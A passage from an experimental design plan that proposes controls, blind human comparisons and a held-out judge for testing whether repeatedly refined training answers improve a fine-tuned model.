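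- **A fifth dataset** should use fresh answers that the refiner writes from the prompt alone. This would separate the benefit of a better author from the benefit of repeated revision.
- **Length** needs two versions of the experiment. In one, the refiner has to keep each answer within 10% of the original's length. In the other, it can write as much as it likes. The difference would show how much of any effect depends on length.
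- **Training settings** should be fixed in advance, including which checkpoint to test, and each model should be trained with several random seeds.

People would then compare the trained models' answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The judge that guided the refinement and a held-out judge from a different model family would rate the same answers. If people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, detecting this with 80% probability takes about 800 comparisons, not counting ties.

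People should also rate a sample of the preferred answers themselves. If the round 10 answers are worse than the round 3 answers, and the model trained on them is also worse, refinement probably went on too long. If the answers are equally good but the round 10 model is worse, the problem is more likely to be how the model learns from them, and changing the loss or the rejected answers might fix it.
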